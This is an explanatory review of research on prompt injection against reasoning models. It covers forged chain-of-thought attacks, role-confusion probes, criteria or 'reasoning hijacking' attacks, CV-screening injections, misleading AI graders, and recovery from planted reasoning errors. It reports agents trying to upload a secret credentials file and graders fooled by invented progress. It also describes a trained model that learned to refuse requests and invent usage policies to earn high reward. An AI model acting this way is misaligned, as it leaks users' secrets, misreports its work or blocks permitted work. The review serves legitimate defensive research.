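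The chat test gave the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT to six OpenAI reasoning models. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0% to 4% of the time, although the jailbreak figures come from OpenAI's model cards. With forged reasoning, the success rate was above 80% for gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models. The attack also worked on models from three other developers: GLM-4.6 (92%), Kimi-K2-Instruct (84%) and MiniMax-M2 (74%).

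The OpenAI models ran at maximum reasoning effort, so too little thinking can't explain these results. In an example that Ye and colleagues published, the model reasoned about the request but adopted the forged argument and continued from it. The model had failed to meet the first of Zaremba and colleagues' four conditions, which is to separate the parts of its input.

Deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to consult its safety rules in writing, may even have made the imitation easier by giving attackers a distinctive style to copy. OpenAI's models at the time reasoned tersely and often discussed safety rules, and Ye and colleagues think this style probably came from that training.

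In the agent test, the model had to summarise a web page and could run commands on a computer that held a file of secret credentials. The page contained a fake command to upload the file, either alone or with forged reasoning to justify it. Ye and colleagues ran each version on 100 pages and counted any attempt to upload the file, even if the upload failed. With the command alone, models tried to upload the file 0% to 2% of the time, except gpt-oss-20b, which tried 26% of the time. With forged reasoning, the rate rose to between 56% and 70% on every model.

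In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands on the page. The agent noted in its reasoning that it shouldn't upload secrets, but then accepted the forged justification and tried to upload them.

### Is it the argument or the style?

Ye and colleagues tested whether the forged passages work by persuading the model. They replaced the justifications with absurd ones, in which the request was acceptable because of, say, the colour of the user's shirt. These succeeded 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible justifications. A model that was weighing the argument should have rejected the absurd version far more often. The forged passages do supply false criteria, but whether those criteria are sensible evidently makes little difference here.

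This result rules out persuasion by a good argument, but it doesn't show that the model mistook the passage for its own reasoning. Perhaps any confident statement that a request is allowed, however silly, makes the model more likely to comply.

The second experiment is evidence against that possibility. Ye and colleagues had a language model reword each forged passage in ordinary prose while keeping its argument. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop in every model. The reworded passages still contained the claim that the request was allowed and a reason for it, so neither the claim nor the reason can account for most of the effect. They may account for a little of it, since 10% is above the rate for plain requests.

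Ye and colleagues also changed one aspect of the style at a time:

| Change to the forged passage | CoTness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Different pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One common two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five common phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Fragmentary sentences made into normal ones | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewording | 20% | 10% |

Sentence structure mattered most, but a single phrase accounted for 19 percentage points. Ye and colleagues report these results for gpt-oss-20b, although that model's success rate was above 80% in their main chat test. The order of the rows is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

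Together the two experiments are strong evidence that style causes the attack to succeed, but they don't show how. Rewording a passage changes many things at once, and the clipped style might work for some reason other than the model mistaking the passage for its own thoughts, for example because it reads like a set of orders.

### Does role confusion cause the obedience?

Ye and colleagues use the probes to answer this question. Across the StrongREJECT attacks on gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Full rewording lowered the forged passages' score to 29% (the table above gives 20%). When Ye and colleagues sorted all 626 attacks by CoTness, the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time and the highest 90%. They could measure CoTness before the model wrote any tokens, so its answer could not have influenced the score.

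But half of these attacks used the original style and half used the reworded version. The two halves differ in both CoTness and success, so the correlation might only reflect the effect of style. Mogford, a professional red-teamer, replicated the work on gpt-oss-20b with one consumer graphics card. Among attacks in the same style, Mogford found that CoTness no longer predicted which would succeed. Mogford also found that about 95% of the internal difference between original and reworded passages lay outside the directions the probe measures. CoTness might therefore predict which attacks succeed without affecting whether they do.

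A direct test would change the model's internal state without changing the text. Mogford tried this in two ways, using 16 harmful questions:

- **Steering.** Mogford pushed the model's internal state along the probe's reasoning direction. CoTness changed but behaviour didn't. This looked like evidence against Ye and colleagues until Mogford tried a direction built specifically to separate successful attacks from refused ones, and that barely changed behaviour either. The method was too weak to show anything.
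- **Patching.** Mogford replaced the internal state for a forged passage with the state for its reworded version, and success fell from 75% to 25%. But a random change of the same size lowered it just as much, so the result says nothing specific about roles.

Mogford concluded that the causal question was still open, with the two earlier clues leaning against role confusion as the mechanism.

Ye, who comments on LessWrong as charlescye, accepted much of this. Ye wrote that the probe's directions are measurements taken downstream of the feature that matters, and that the team's early steering results had not been robust. Ye also conceded that the style experiment makes other explanations hard to rule out. In Ye's account, the causal claim is that role confusion leads to obedience, and pushing on the probe's direction does not test it.

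Ye's better evidence comes from a separate experiment with fake user commands. Ye and colleagues kept the wording of one command to upload the secrets file fixed and put 212 different frames of text around it. Some frames attributed the command to the user, some attributed it to a tool, and some gave no source. Frames that attributed it to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

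Userness also predicted success among frames that named the same source. In a logistic regression that controlled for the declared role, the coefficient on Userness was 6.01, so each ten-percentage-point rise multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

The argument from this experiment resembles one that economists use when they can't control a cause directly. They find something that shifts the cause at random and see whether the outcome shifts too. Here the frame shifts the perceived role while the command stays fixed. Ye argues that any hidden factor behind both Userness and obedience would have to vary with the true labels, respond to false declarations and affect compliance. A factor that did all three, Ye argues, would be role perception or part of it.

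That argument is reasonable, but it requires the frames to affect obedience only through the perceived role. A frame that presents the command as an entry in an old log might also make the command look already carried out. Ye could reply that a role also conveys whether a command is live or merely on record, but defining roles that broadly makes the claim harder to refute.

A later steering experiment on gpt-oss-20b tested the role of confusion about fake user commands directly. Researchers measured how the model's internal state differed between the same command with a user declaration and with a tool declaration, then added that difference to the model's state. Attack success rose from almost zero to nearly 80%, a much larger effect than a random change to the state had. This is fairly good evidence that role confusion makes this one model obey fake user commands. The researchers did not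 run the same test on forged reasoning, which has a real effect, but role confusion remains a plausible explanation for it.

### Models probed and models only attacked

Probes need access to hidden states, which outsiders have only for models with downloadable weights. Ye and colleagues' evidence is therefore uneven:

| Model | Probed on ordinary conversations | Probed during attacks | Attacked with forged reasoning |
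|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | No | No |
| o4-mini and three GPT-5 models | No | No | Yes |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct, MiniMax-M2 | No | No | Yes |

For o4-mini and the GPT-5 models, role confusion is inferred from behaviour. Forged reasoning worked on them, and it worked much less well after rewording. That is consistent with the theory, but nobody outside OpenAI can check CoTness in these models.

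Ye and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a text's label and its probe score could expose an injection before the model responds. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the probes to detect injections in one Qwen and one Gemma model, measuring how strongly untrusted text registered as system text. Detection results ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. So the probe scores help detect injections in these other models too, but not reliably.

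### Fake reasoning in an open competition

Ye and colleagues chose their own attack and tests, whereas hundreds of people could try any attack they liked in the prompt injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. The competition had 41 scenarios involving assistants with access to tools, coding agents, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. In nearly every scenario, an attack had to trigger the harmful action and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user.

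Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, with an average of four strategies per attempt. Fake chain of thought had the highest success rate, 4.3% over 13,878 attempts, compared with about 3.2% for the competition as a whole. Telling the agent to stop thinking critically came second at 4.1%, and promises of reward or punishment came third at 4.0%. With that many attempts, a lead of 0.2 percentage points over second place could easily be chance, especially since some contestants repeated a favourite strategy many times. It is more impressive that fake reasoning was among the three best strategies against GPT, Claude and open-weight models alike.

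The competition's 4.3% isn't comparable to the 56% to 70% in Ye and colleagues' agent test, because the competition counted every failed draft as an attempt, usually required concealment, and used different models and tasks.

Fake reasoning worked well even though most of the models had their thinking switched off. This casts doubt on the idea that it works by passing for real reasoning, since those models weren't writing any reasoning it could be confused with. Kimi-K2-Instruct, on which Ye and colleagues' attack succeeded 84% of the time, also answers without an extended thinking stage.

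One possible explanation is that training leaves a model inclined to trust text that looks like reasoning, even when the model isn't producing any reasoning itself. Another is that a passage planning an action step by step makes the action a natural continuation, whoever seems to have written it. We can't tell from the competition which explanation is right. Dziemian and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the strategy would work as well with thinking switched on, though Ye and colleagues' attacks on OpenAI's reasoning models suggest that it can.

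Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Fake reasoning succeeded 27% of the time. Three other strategies each succeeded around 30% of the time: supplying the text of a harmful tool call, imitating the symbols that separate parts of a conversation, and inventing user and assistant messages. The researchers suggest that fake reasoning transfers less well because models write their reasoning in different formats. Ye and colleagues' theory would predict this, since a passage that sounds like one model's reasoning may not sound like another's.

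Several of the strategies that transferred best also misrepresent where text comes from. The most reusable family of attacks described the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, so that planted instructions looked like commands from the system. With only small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Attacks also transferred very unevenly between models. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. Apparently, training had taught the stronger models to reject the simpler tricks, and the attacks that still worked exploited a weakness most models share.

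### Have developers trained against it?

AI developers have had the chance to learn about this kind of attack. Ye and Cui created theirs in late 2025 for a contest in which OpenAI invited people to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* reports that they presented it at the closing symposium, where researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic also spoke. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that the organisers of the 2026 competition give each AI company the successful attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, so that it can train defences.

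By June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models could mostly resist forged reasoning. They gave no success rates, and the claim rests on their own observation, not a developer's account of its training. They also think the models learned the wrong method, which seems to be detecting text that doesn't sound like their own reasoning rather than reading the labels correctly. If so, a closer imitation of a model's style might still succeed.

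Such a defence could also have a downside, because a model that can't use labels to tell which reasoning is its own has to treat all reasoning-like text as suspect, including what it has just written. Ye and colleagues argue that it would then act less consistently on its own conclusions, and its chain of thought would become a poorer guide to its behaviour. The evidence for this is thin so far. charlescye reports only an anecdotal impression that models good at detecting tampered text are also good at resisting injections.

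Some distrust of its own reasoning may be useful, since a self-check helps only if the model can reject its earlier steps. The harm depends on whether the distrust comes from finding a mistake or from unfamiliar wording. Developers can best find out which, because they can run role probes on the hidden states of their own closed models.

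## Can an attacker change how a model judges without changing its task?

Attackers usually forge reasoning to get a model to do something it should refuse. An attacker who only wants a favourable verdict just needs to change how the model judges. For instance, the stationery shop could use a false definition of "urgent" to get its newsletter filed under "today" while the assistant went on sorting the email as the user asked.

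### Hijacking the goal or the reasoning

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, distinguish this kind of attack from the better-known kind. In goal hijacking, planted text makes the model drop its task and follow the attacker's orders instead. In reasoning hijacking, the model keeps its task but carries it out by a false rule. They count an attack as reasoning hijacking if it meets three conditions:

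1. The task instruction stays the same.
2. No planted text directly orders a particular label or a different task.
3. The model's final label differs from the one it gives without the planted text.

The paper's example is an assistant that filters spam. A spammer could order it to mark an email as safe, which would be goal hijacking. The spammer could instead add a supposed update to the rules, under which only emails with active links count as spam. If the spam email has no links, the assistant can apply the new rule correctly and still let it through.

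Liu and colleagues call their version of this a criteria attack. It exploits models' tendency to state criteria before giving a verdict, and then to keep the verdict consistent with them. The planted text treats a feature that is common in spam but missing from this email as a requirement for spam. The logic is bad, because even if most spam contains links, an email without links can still be spam.

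The planted text also includes a worked check of the email against the false rule. This check resembles a model's own deliberation, so role confusion may be part of the explanation. The check also ends by stating the wrong label, which makes it less clear that the second condition is met. The label isn't given as an order, but a model could copy it without adopting the rule.

### How often false criteria worked

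Liu and colleagues tested the attack on five open models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral-3.2-24B, Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-20b. The models had to check 1,000 emails for spam, 1,000 Wikipedia comments for toxicity and 2,000 film reviews for negative sentiment. The success rate is the share of initially correct classifications that the attack flipped, so a model's ordinary mistakes don't count as successes.

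The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on spam. Each defence is extra wording in the prompt. The Combined attack uses several goal-hijacking tricks together, and the Topic Attack leads the model gradually from the email's subject to a planted instruction.

| Attack | No defence | Instruction defence | Reminder defence | Sandwich defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined (goal hijacking) | 100.0% | 64.2% | 95.8% | 79.0% |
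| Topic Attack (goal hijacking) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Criteria attack | 92.7% | 86.9% | 92.4% | 94.2% |

The instruction defence cut the Combined attack's success rate by more than a third but barely affected the criteria attack's. The difference was larger on toxic comments, where the defence cut the Combined attack's success rate from 55.2% to 7.5% and the criteria attack's only from 89.9% to 85.4%.

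The Topic Attack was stronger than the criteria attack on this model. It succeeded every time in all three tasks, though it needed about twice as much planted text. It was less reliable against Gemma-3-27B, where its success rate fell to 45.6% on film reviews with the instruction defence. The criteria attack's success rate never fell below 93% on that model, so its main advantage seems to be consistency.

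Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to find out which ones mattered. These are the results for Qwen3-4B without any defence:

| Version of the attack | Spam | Toxic comments | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chosen rules with a worked check | 92.7% | 89.9% | 78.2% |
| One chosen rule with a worked check | 90.3% | 86.6% | 91.4% |
| Random rules with a worked check | 89.7% | 68.5% | 42.1% |
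| Chosen rules without a worked check | 59.2% | 61.6% | 35.3% |

The worked check mattered most. On spam, random rules did almost as well as carefully chosen ones, so the show of reasoning and its stated verdict probably had more effect than the rule itself. Ye and colleagues similarly found that absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. On film reviews, however, the choice of rule made a large difference.

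The last row is the best test of false criteria on their own. A bare rule of about 55 tokens still flipped more than half of the correct spam labels. So false criteria work without fake reasoning to support them, but their effect is smaller than in the headline figures.

The attack also works without inside knowledge. When Liu and colleagues derived the false rules from 1,000 artificial emails instead of real ones, the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time against Gemma. Vulnerability varied by task, with gpt-oss-20b unusually resistant on toxic comments and Qwen3-30B on film reviews, but every model had at least one task where some version of the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

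Models were more vulnerable on the tasks they were better at, with a correlation of 0.62 between accuracy and attack success. Liu and colleagues suggest that models solve easy tasks with shortcuts, and that an attacker only has to replace one shortcut with another. That is plausible, but five models and three tasks give only 15 data points, and the tasks differ in many other ways. The experiment didn't vary how long each model reasoned, so we don't know whether more reasoning would have exposed the false rule.

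### Why defences against changed goals miss it

Some defences go beyond prompt wording and retrain the model. StruQ puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the first. SecAlign trains it on pairs of responses to the same injected input, so that it learns to prefer the one that follows the legitimate instruction. Liu and colleagues tested both:

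| Attack | StruQ: spam | StruQ: toxic | StruQ: reviews | SecAlign: spam | SecAlign: toxic | SecAlign: reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 16.5% | 18.1% | 11.0% | 12.2% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Topic Attack | 39.6% | 12.3% | 7.2% | 84.8% | 15.4% | 3.4% |
| Criteria attack | 58.9% | 47.3% | 56.1% | 55.3% | 15.2% | 22.8% |

Both defences teach a model which sources' instructions to follow. A false criterion can get past them because it looks like information, and a spam filter has to use the information in an email to judge it. The filter can ignore every instruction in the email and still judge the email by its false claim about what counts as spam.

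The results against SecAlign only partly fit this explanation. The criteria attack succeeded only 15.2% of the time on toxic comments, and the Topic Attack did considerably better on spam. Perhaps training a model to ignore planted orders also makes it less likely to follow text that resembles guidance.

A monitor that checks whether the model is still doing its job wouldn't help much either. Liu and colleagues gave Gemma small extra requirements along with the spam task, such as answering in a particular data format. Under the criteria attack, Gemma still seemed to be following its instructions, and in a sense it was. It used the format 98% of the time, compared with at most 49% under the goal-hijacking attacks.

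The criteria attack was easier to detect in the model's internal state. A measure of how much the model attends to its original instruction fell in all three tasks. It fell less than under goal hijacking, but enough to distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones. A developer with access to the model's internals could use this drop as a warning sign, at least until attackers learned to avoid causing it.

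### Training a model to reason about conflicts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reasoning as the defence in *ReasAlign*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to break its input into subtasks, take what is useful from the outside data, identify any planted instruction that conflicts with the user's request, and then finish the user's task. To make the training examples, they took questions about Wikipedia passages and inserted unrelated instructions into the passages. Another model wrote the reasoning for these examples, and they highlighted the planted instructions to make sure that model noticed them.

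The ReasAlign paper also trained a second model on the same examples with the reasoning removed, to test whether the reasoning mattered or only the extra safety data. On SEP, a benchmark of planted instructions, attacks succeeded 66.9% of the time against this second model, which answered directly, and 1.1% of the time against ReasAlign. On another benchmark, CyberSecEval2, the rates were 21.8% and 3.6%.

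ReasAlign has a further advantage in this comparison because it writes three candidates for each reasoning step and a separate judge model picks the best. But with one candidate per step, the SEP rate was still only 4.6%, so the reasoning accounts for nearly all of the improvement. This is some of the clearest evidence that a self-check can stop prompt injections when a model has learned what to check for.

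The reasoning also made the model better at following legitimate instructions in outside data. Many CyberSecEval2 tasks include such instructions, as when a user asks an assistant to do what an email requests. ReasAlign completed 94.6% of the tasks under attack, while Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign that tends to ignore all instructions in outside data, completed 56.4%.

Li and colleagues did not test ReasAlign on false criteria, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would do as well against them. Its training examples contained instructions unrelated to the user's question, whereas a false definition of spam is on topic and contains no instructions. A model looking for useful information in an email might even pick out the definition as helpful. The judge model learned to prefer reasoning that serves the user's request over reasoning that follows a planted instruction, so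 it might not reject reasoning that adopts a false rule but still appears to serve the request.

Developers could add false criteria to the training examples and teach the model to identify who is entitled to set the standard. Legitimate standards sometimes come from outside the system prompt. If a user attaches an expense claim and a company policy and asks the model to check the claim against the policy, the model would have to work out from the request that only the policy sets the rules.

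An easier option would be to define the standard in the trusted instructions. If the system prompt defined spam in detail, a planted definition would contradict it, and the model could find the conflict. This would also help meet the second of Zaremba and colleagues' conditions, that a specification settles the case. It can't solve the problem completely, because people often use language models for tasks whose criteria they can't fully write down in advance.

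### Screening job applicants

Recruiters have a similar problem when they use models to screen CVs, because the applicant writes the whole document and has a strong reason to influence the result. Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, asked two versions of Qwen3 30B, one with extended reasoning and one without, to recommend one of three invented candidates for a data science job in Mannheim. The strongest candidate had a doctorate in computational linguistics, while the weakest had a business degree and experience as a supermarket cashier. Both versions chose the strongest candidate when the CVs were clean.

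Wirth then hid white text in the cashier's CV, ordering the model to recommend the cashier, and both versions did. The standard version made up Python experience, which a recruiter could have caught by reading the CV. The reasoning version planned how to make the cashier look good, then argued that the cashier would fit in easily as a native German speaker. That argument is harder to catch because the cashier really is a native German speaker.

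A second attack instructed the model to present particular weaknesses as strengths, including a mediocre grade. The standard version of the model left the grade out. The reasoning version praised the grade as a rejection of grade inflation. But elsewhere in the letter it wrote that it had "reframed" the candidate's basic database skills, which revealed the manipulation.

By Liu and colleagues' definition this is goal hijacking, because the hidden text contained an instruction to produce that outcome. The result suggests that once an attack has succeeded, reasoning can help the model write a more convincing justification for the people who read its output. But the study is very small. It used three CVs and one model family, and didn't measure how often either behaviour occurs. Wirth presents the results as a possible risk, not a general rule. The two versions were also trained differently,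 so we can't be sure that reasoning explains the difference.

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that comes closer to reasoning hijacking. They had models rank ten equally experienced candidates over 100 rounds and added one sentence to a single CV. The sentence either ordered the model to rate the candidate above everyone else or described the candidate as exceptionally well qualified, without giving evidence.

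| Model | Average places gained from praise | Average places gained from an order |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Empty praise worked as well as an order on DeepSeek, so a filter that removed only orders would have left the model just as vulnerable. Real differences between candidates reduced the effect of praise but didn't eliminate it. When half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five, praise still moved a less experienced candidate up an average of 3.0 places on DeepSeek. The benefit also shrank as more candidates used the same trick, and nearly vanished when eight in ten did.

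Most hidden injections in real CVs contain no instructions. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 CVs and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. More than 90% of these contained only hidden material such as lists of skills or invented experience. Two general-purpose detectors, which look mainly for commands, caught 7% and 5% of a sample of injected CVs.

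These applicants planted false facts, not false criteria, and some of the CVs date from 2019, when the target was probably keyword-matching software. Zhang and colleagues built better detectors by looking for text that a computer can extract but a person can't see. This works well for white text on a white page, but it wouldn't catch a false criterion printed in ordinary type, which an applicant could pass off as a remark about what the job requires.

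A recent court case falls between the two kinds of hijacking. According to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for hiding white text in a petition. The text instructed the court's AI tools to review the petition but not to challenge it. The lawyers plainly gave the tools an order, but they left the review task in place and tried to remove the scrutiny that made it useful.

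### Misleading a model that grades other models

Developers also use models to grade the work of other models, to compare them and to produce reward scores for training. The grader often reads the model's reasoning as well as its result. *Gaming the Judge* tested how much that reasoning can mislead the grader. The researchers took 800 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites and rewrote only the agents' reasoning. The actions and screenshots stayed the same, so any change in the grader's verdict came from the rewriting.

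In one case, the agent chose the wrong check-in date for a hotel, and the grader marked the task as failed. After a rewrite claimed the date was correct, the grader passed it, even though the record still showed the wrong date. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that inventing progress in this way made GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V pass 20 to 30 percentage points more of the failed tasks. Merely sounding more confident added 5 to 10 points. One strategy was close to a criteria attack, since it redefined the task so that partial work seemed to complete it.

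Letting the grader reason for longer helped somewhat. Invented progress increased Claude Sonnet 4's false passes by roughly 36% when it could use 1,000 reasoning tokens, and by 22% when it could use 8,000. Warning graders not to trust the agent's reasoning also helped, but graders that resisted manipulation tended to reject more genuine successes. Hiding the reasoning altogether also led graders to reject more genuine successes, about 13 percentage points more for o4-mini. These defences seem to make graders stricter without making them much better at telling real progress from invented progress.

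Whether a reasoning model is a safer grader than an ordinary model may depend on what it is grading. In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to choose between two answers after adding fake reasoning in favour of the wrong one. Reasoning models were more robust than ordinary models on factual questions but less robust on questions of preference. Prompting models to reflect again improved accuracy by up to 10% on factual questions, but sometimes lowered reasoning models' accuracy by 8% on questions of preference.

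This resembles the difference between clear and ambiguous rules in Zaremba and colleagues' experiments. A model can check a factual claim against what it knows, but it has less to check a matter of taste against, so checking again may only lead it to give the fake argument more weight. However, the comparison is between different models, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

Weak graders can also fall for much simpler tricks. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive wording raised the scores of incorrect mathematics solutions by up to 8% on average, and that larger models were not much more resistant. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes graders that marked answers correct when they contained only a phrase that sounded like the start of a solution. Additional training greatly reduced that problem, which suggests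 that developers can counter specific tricks once they know about them.

A false standard can arise even without a human attacker. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a small Llama model to earn high scores from a grader, then had a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, assess the results. The Llama model learned tricks that gpt-oss-120b marked down when the grader didn't reason, but when the grader did, gpt-oss-120b also gave it higher scores, so it seemed to have really improved.

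The outputs showed that the Llama model had instead learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. In effect, it supplied both the rule and the judgment, much like the planted text in a criteria attack. On a creative writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons.

gpt-oss-120b was using its high reasoning setting, and its instructions already included a rule against outputs designed to win high scores. Neither stopped it from accepting the invented policies. The training ran for up to 1,200 steps, which gave the Llama model far more practice against a grader than most outside attackers would get. Still, a company that trains its models this way gives them the same practice.

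An attacker could also change the grader's own instructions. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for small edits to a grading rubric that left the grader's results on a standard benchmark intact but made it less accurate elsewhere. Accuracy fell by up to 9.5% on judgements of helpfulness and 27.9% on judgements of harmlessness, and models trained on the resulting grades learned the bias. Using several graders or more benchmarks reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A source check can't help, because the false criteria come from the document the grader is supposed to trust.

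## Does a model notice a false step in its own reasoning?

A model that checks its own work has a harder task than a grader, which can treat the reasoning it reads as someone else's. The model has to find fault with text it takes to be its own, and everything it writes next depends on that text. It has to recognise a bad thought and also recover from one that is already in its reasoning. In experiments in 2025, open models were much better at recognising bad thoughts than at recovering from them. Later work found that models recover well from some kinds of planted error, and that developers can train them to recover from others.

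### Recognising and recovering

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested both abilities with the same material. They prepared four kinds of unhelpful thought:

- **Uninformative:** filler that sounds like reasoning but contains nothing about the problem.
- **Irrelevant:** reasoning that solves a completely different question.
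- **Misdirecting:** reasoning that solves a slightly altered version of the question.
- **Incorrect:** reasoning about the right question that reaches a wrong answer.

The main tests used five DeepSeek R1-Distill models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions in mathematics, science and coding. In the recognition test, a model was given a question and a thought, and had to judge the thought, for instance on whether it addressed the question. Most models did well, and the large ones were almost perfect on irrelevant thoughts. But the models did badly on incorrect thoughts, identifying them much less reliably than they solved the same questions from scratch.

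In the recovery test, Yang and colleagues placed the thought at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there, so it could abandon the thought and start again. Accuracy fell for every kind of thought, and in the worst case the model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Irrelevant thoughts caused some of the largest drops, even though the models could easily recognise them when asked.

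Larger models were no safer than smaller ones, and were more likely to continue a line of thought inserted into their reasoning. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern.

Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures and found that it continued with the wrong topic in 28 of them. In 29 of the 30, the model stopped at least once to re-examine something, but it checked a step within the irrelevant problem and never checked whether it was solving the right one.

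Telling the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding a sentence of doubt directly after the planted thought raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect thoughts and complete misdirecting ones. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy on those two kinds.

The researchers also tried a jailbreak by planting a harmful question in the model's reasoning while it worked on a harmless one. The smallest model in each family resisted best. When the attack came through the user's message instead, the larger R1-Distill models resisted better. A developer who tests only one route could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

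### When recovery works

A larger study, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), reached a much more favourable result. The researchers tested nine open reasoning models on 1,157 mathematics, science and logic problems that the models could already solve. They interrupted each model's reasoning at one of five points, tampered with it and had the model continue eight times. Most of the changes affected only the latest step. They included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated chain of thought.

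In most settings, the models still solved nearly every problem in a majority of the eight continuations. Larger models generally recovered better, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row.

von Recum and colleagues argue that the earlier test was less realistic because it did not use the model's own reasoning at all. That is a fair criticism, but the two results are compatible. A model interrupted partway still has its own correct work in front of it, and these were problems it was known to be able to solve. In Yang and colleagues' test, the planted thought set the direction from the first word, and only the question itself pointed the other way.

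Some of the newer data support this reading. Tampering early did more harm than tampering late. On the logic problems, the researchers also added "Wait" after the planted text. When that text was the start of an unrelated chain of thought, inserted a tenth of the way into the reasoning, this raised the recovery rate by an average of 20.5 percentage points, so the models had been failing on at least a fifth of those problems. After a wrong step, it raised the rate by less than one point, because the models seldom failed to recover even without it.

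Expressions of doubt seem to matter for recovery. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences questioned what came before. That share jumped after most kinds of tampering, then returned to normal within about five sentences. The exception was when another model reworded the reasoning so far without altering its content. The rewording removed most of the hedging, the reasoning model continued in the same confident style, and the share of doubting sentences fell to about 8%. Rewording lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the invented facts. An attacker might weaken a self-check just by making the reasoning sound confident, though nobody in this study tried it as an attack.

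### Errors with the model's name on them

A model may also overlook an error because of where the error appears. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and compared how often the model still reached the right answer. Tsui's measure of the difference is

$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \dfrac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$

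The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. With a blind spot that large, a model that corrected 80% of the user's errors would correct only about 28% of identical errors in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

The models evidently had the knowledge to correct the error, because adding "Wait" after it reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem to training data. In several standard collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no word that signals a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 examples of error correction cut the blind spot by 76%, so reasoning models probably have a smaller one.

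Tests with planted errors exaggerate the problem for everyday use. When Tsui presented real model mistakes as if the user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. But an attacker can choose the error. If a model takes forged reasoning in a web page for its own, it might also be less likely to correct that reasoning.

### Correct working, wrong total

Suppose a model multiplies 38 by 27. It writes 38 × 20 = 760 and 38 × 7 = 266, and adds them to get 1,026. An attacker then changes the total to 1,036 and leaves the other steps unchanged. A model that checks by estimating 40 × 25 = 1,000 would catch a total of 9,026, but it will find 1,036 plausible. Checking the last digit won't help either, since 8 × 7 ends in 6 and so does the false total. The model has to add 760 and 266 again to find the error.

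Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on much larger numbers in *Process or Result?*. DeepSeek-R1 correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 and got 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed one digit, making it 159,973,389,714,262. They then gave R1 the question again with the altered working, which they described as its previous thought. R1 redid the multiplication. Its last line added 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180, which gives the correct product, but R1 wrote down the altered one.

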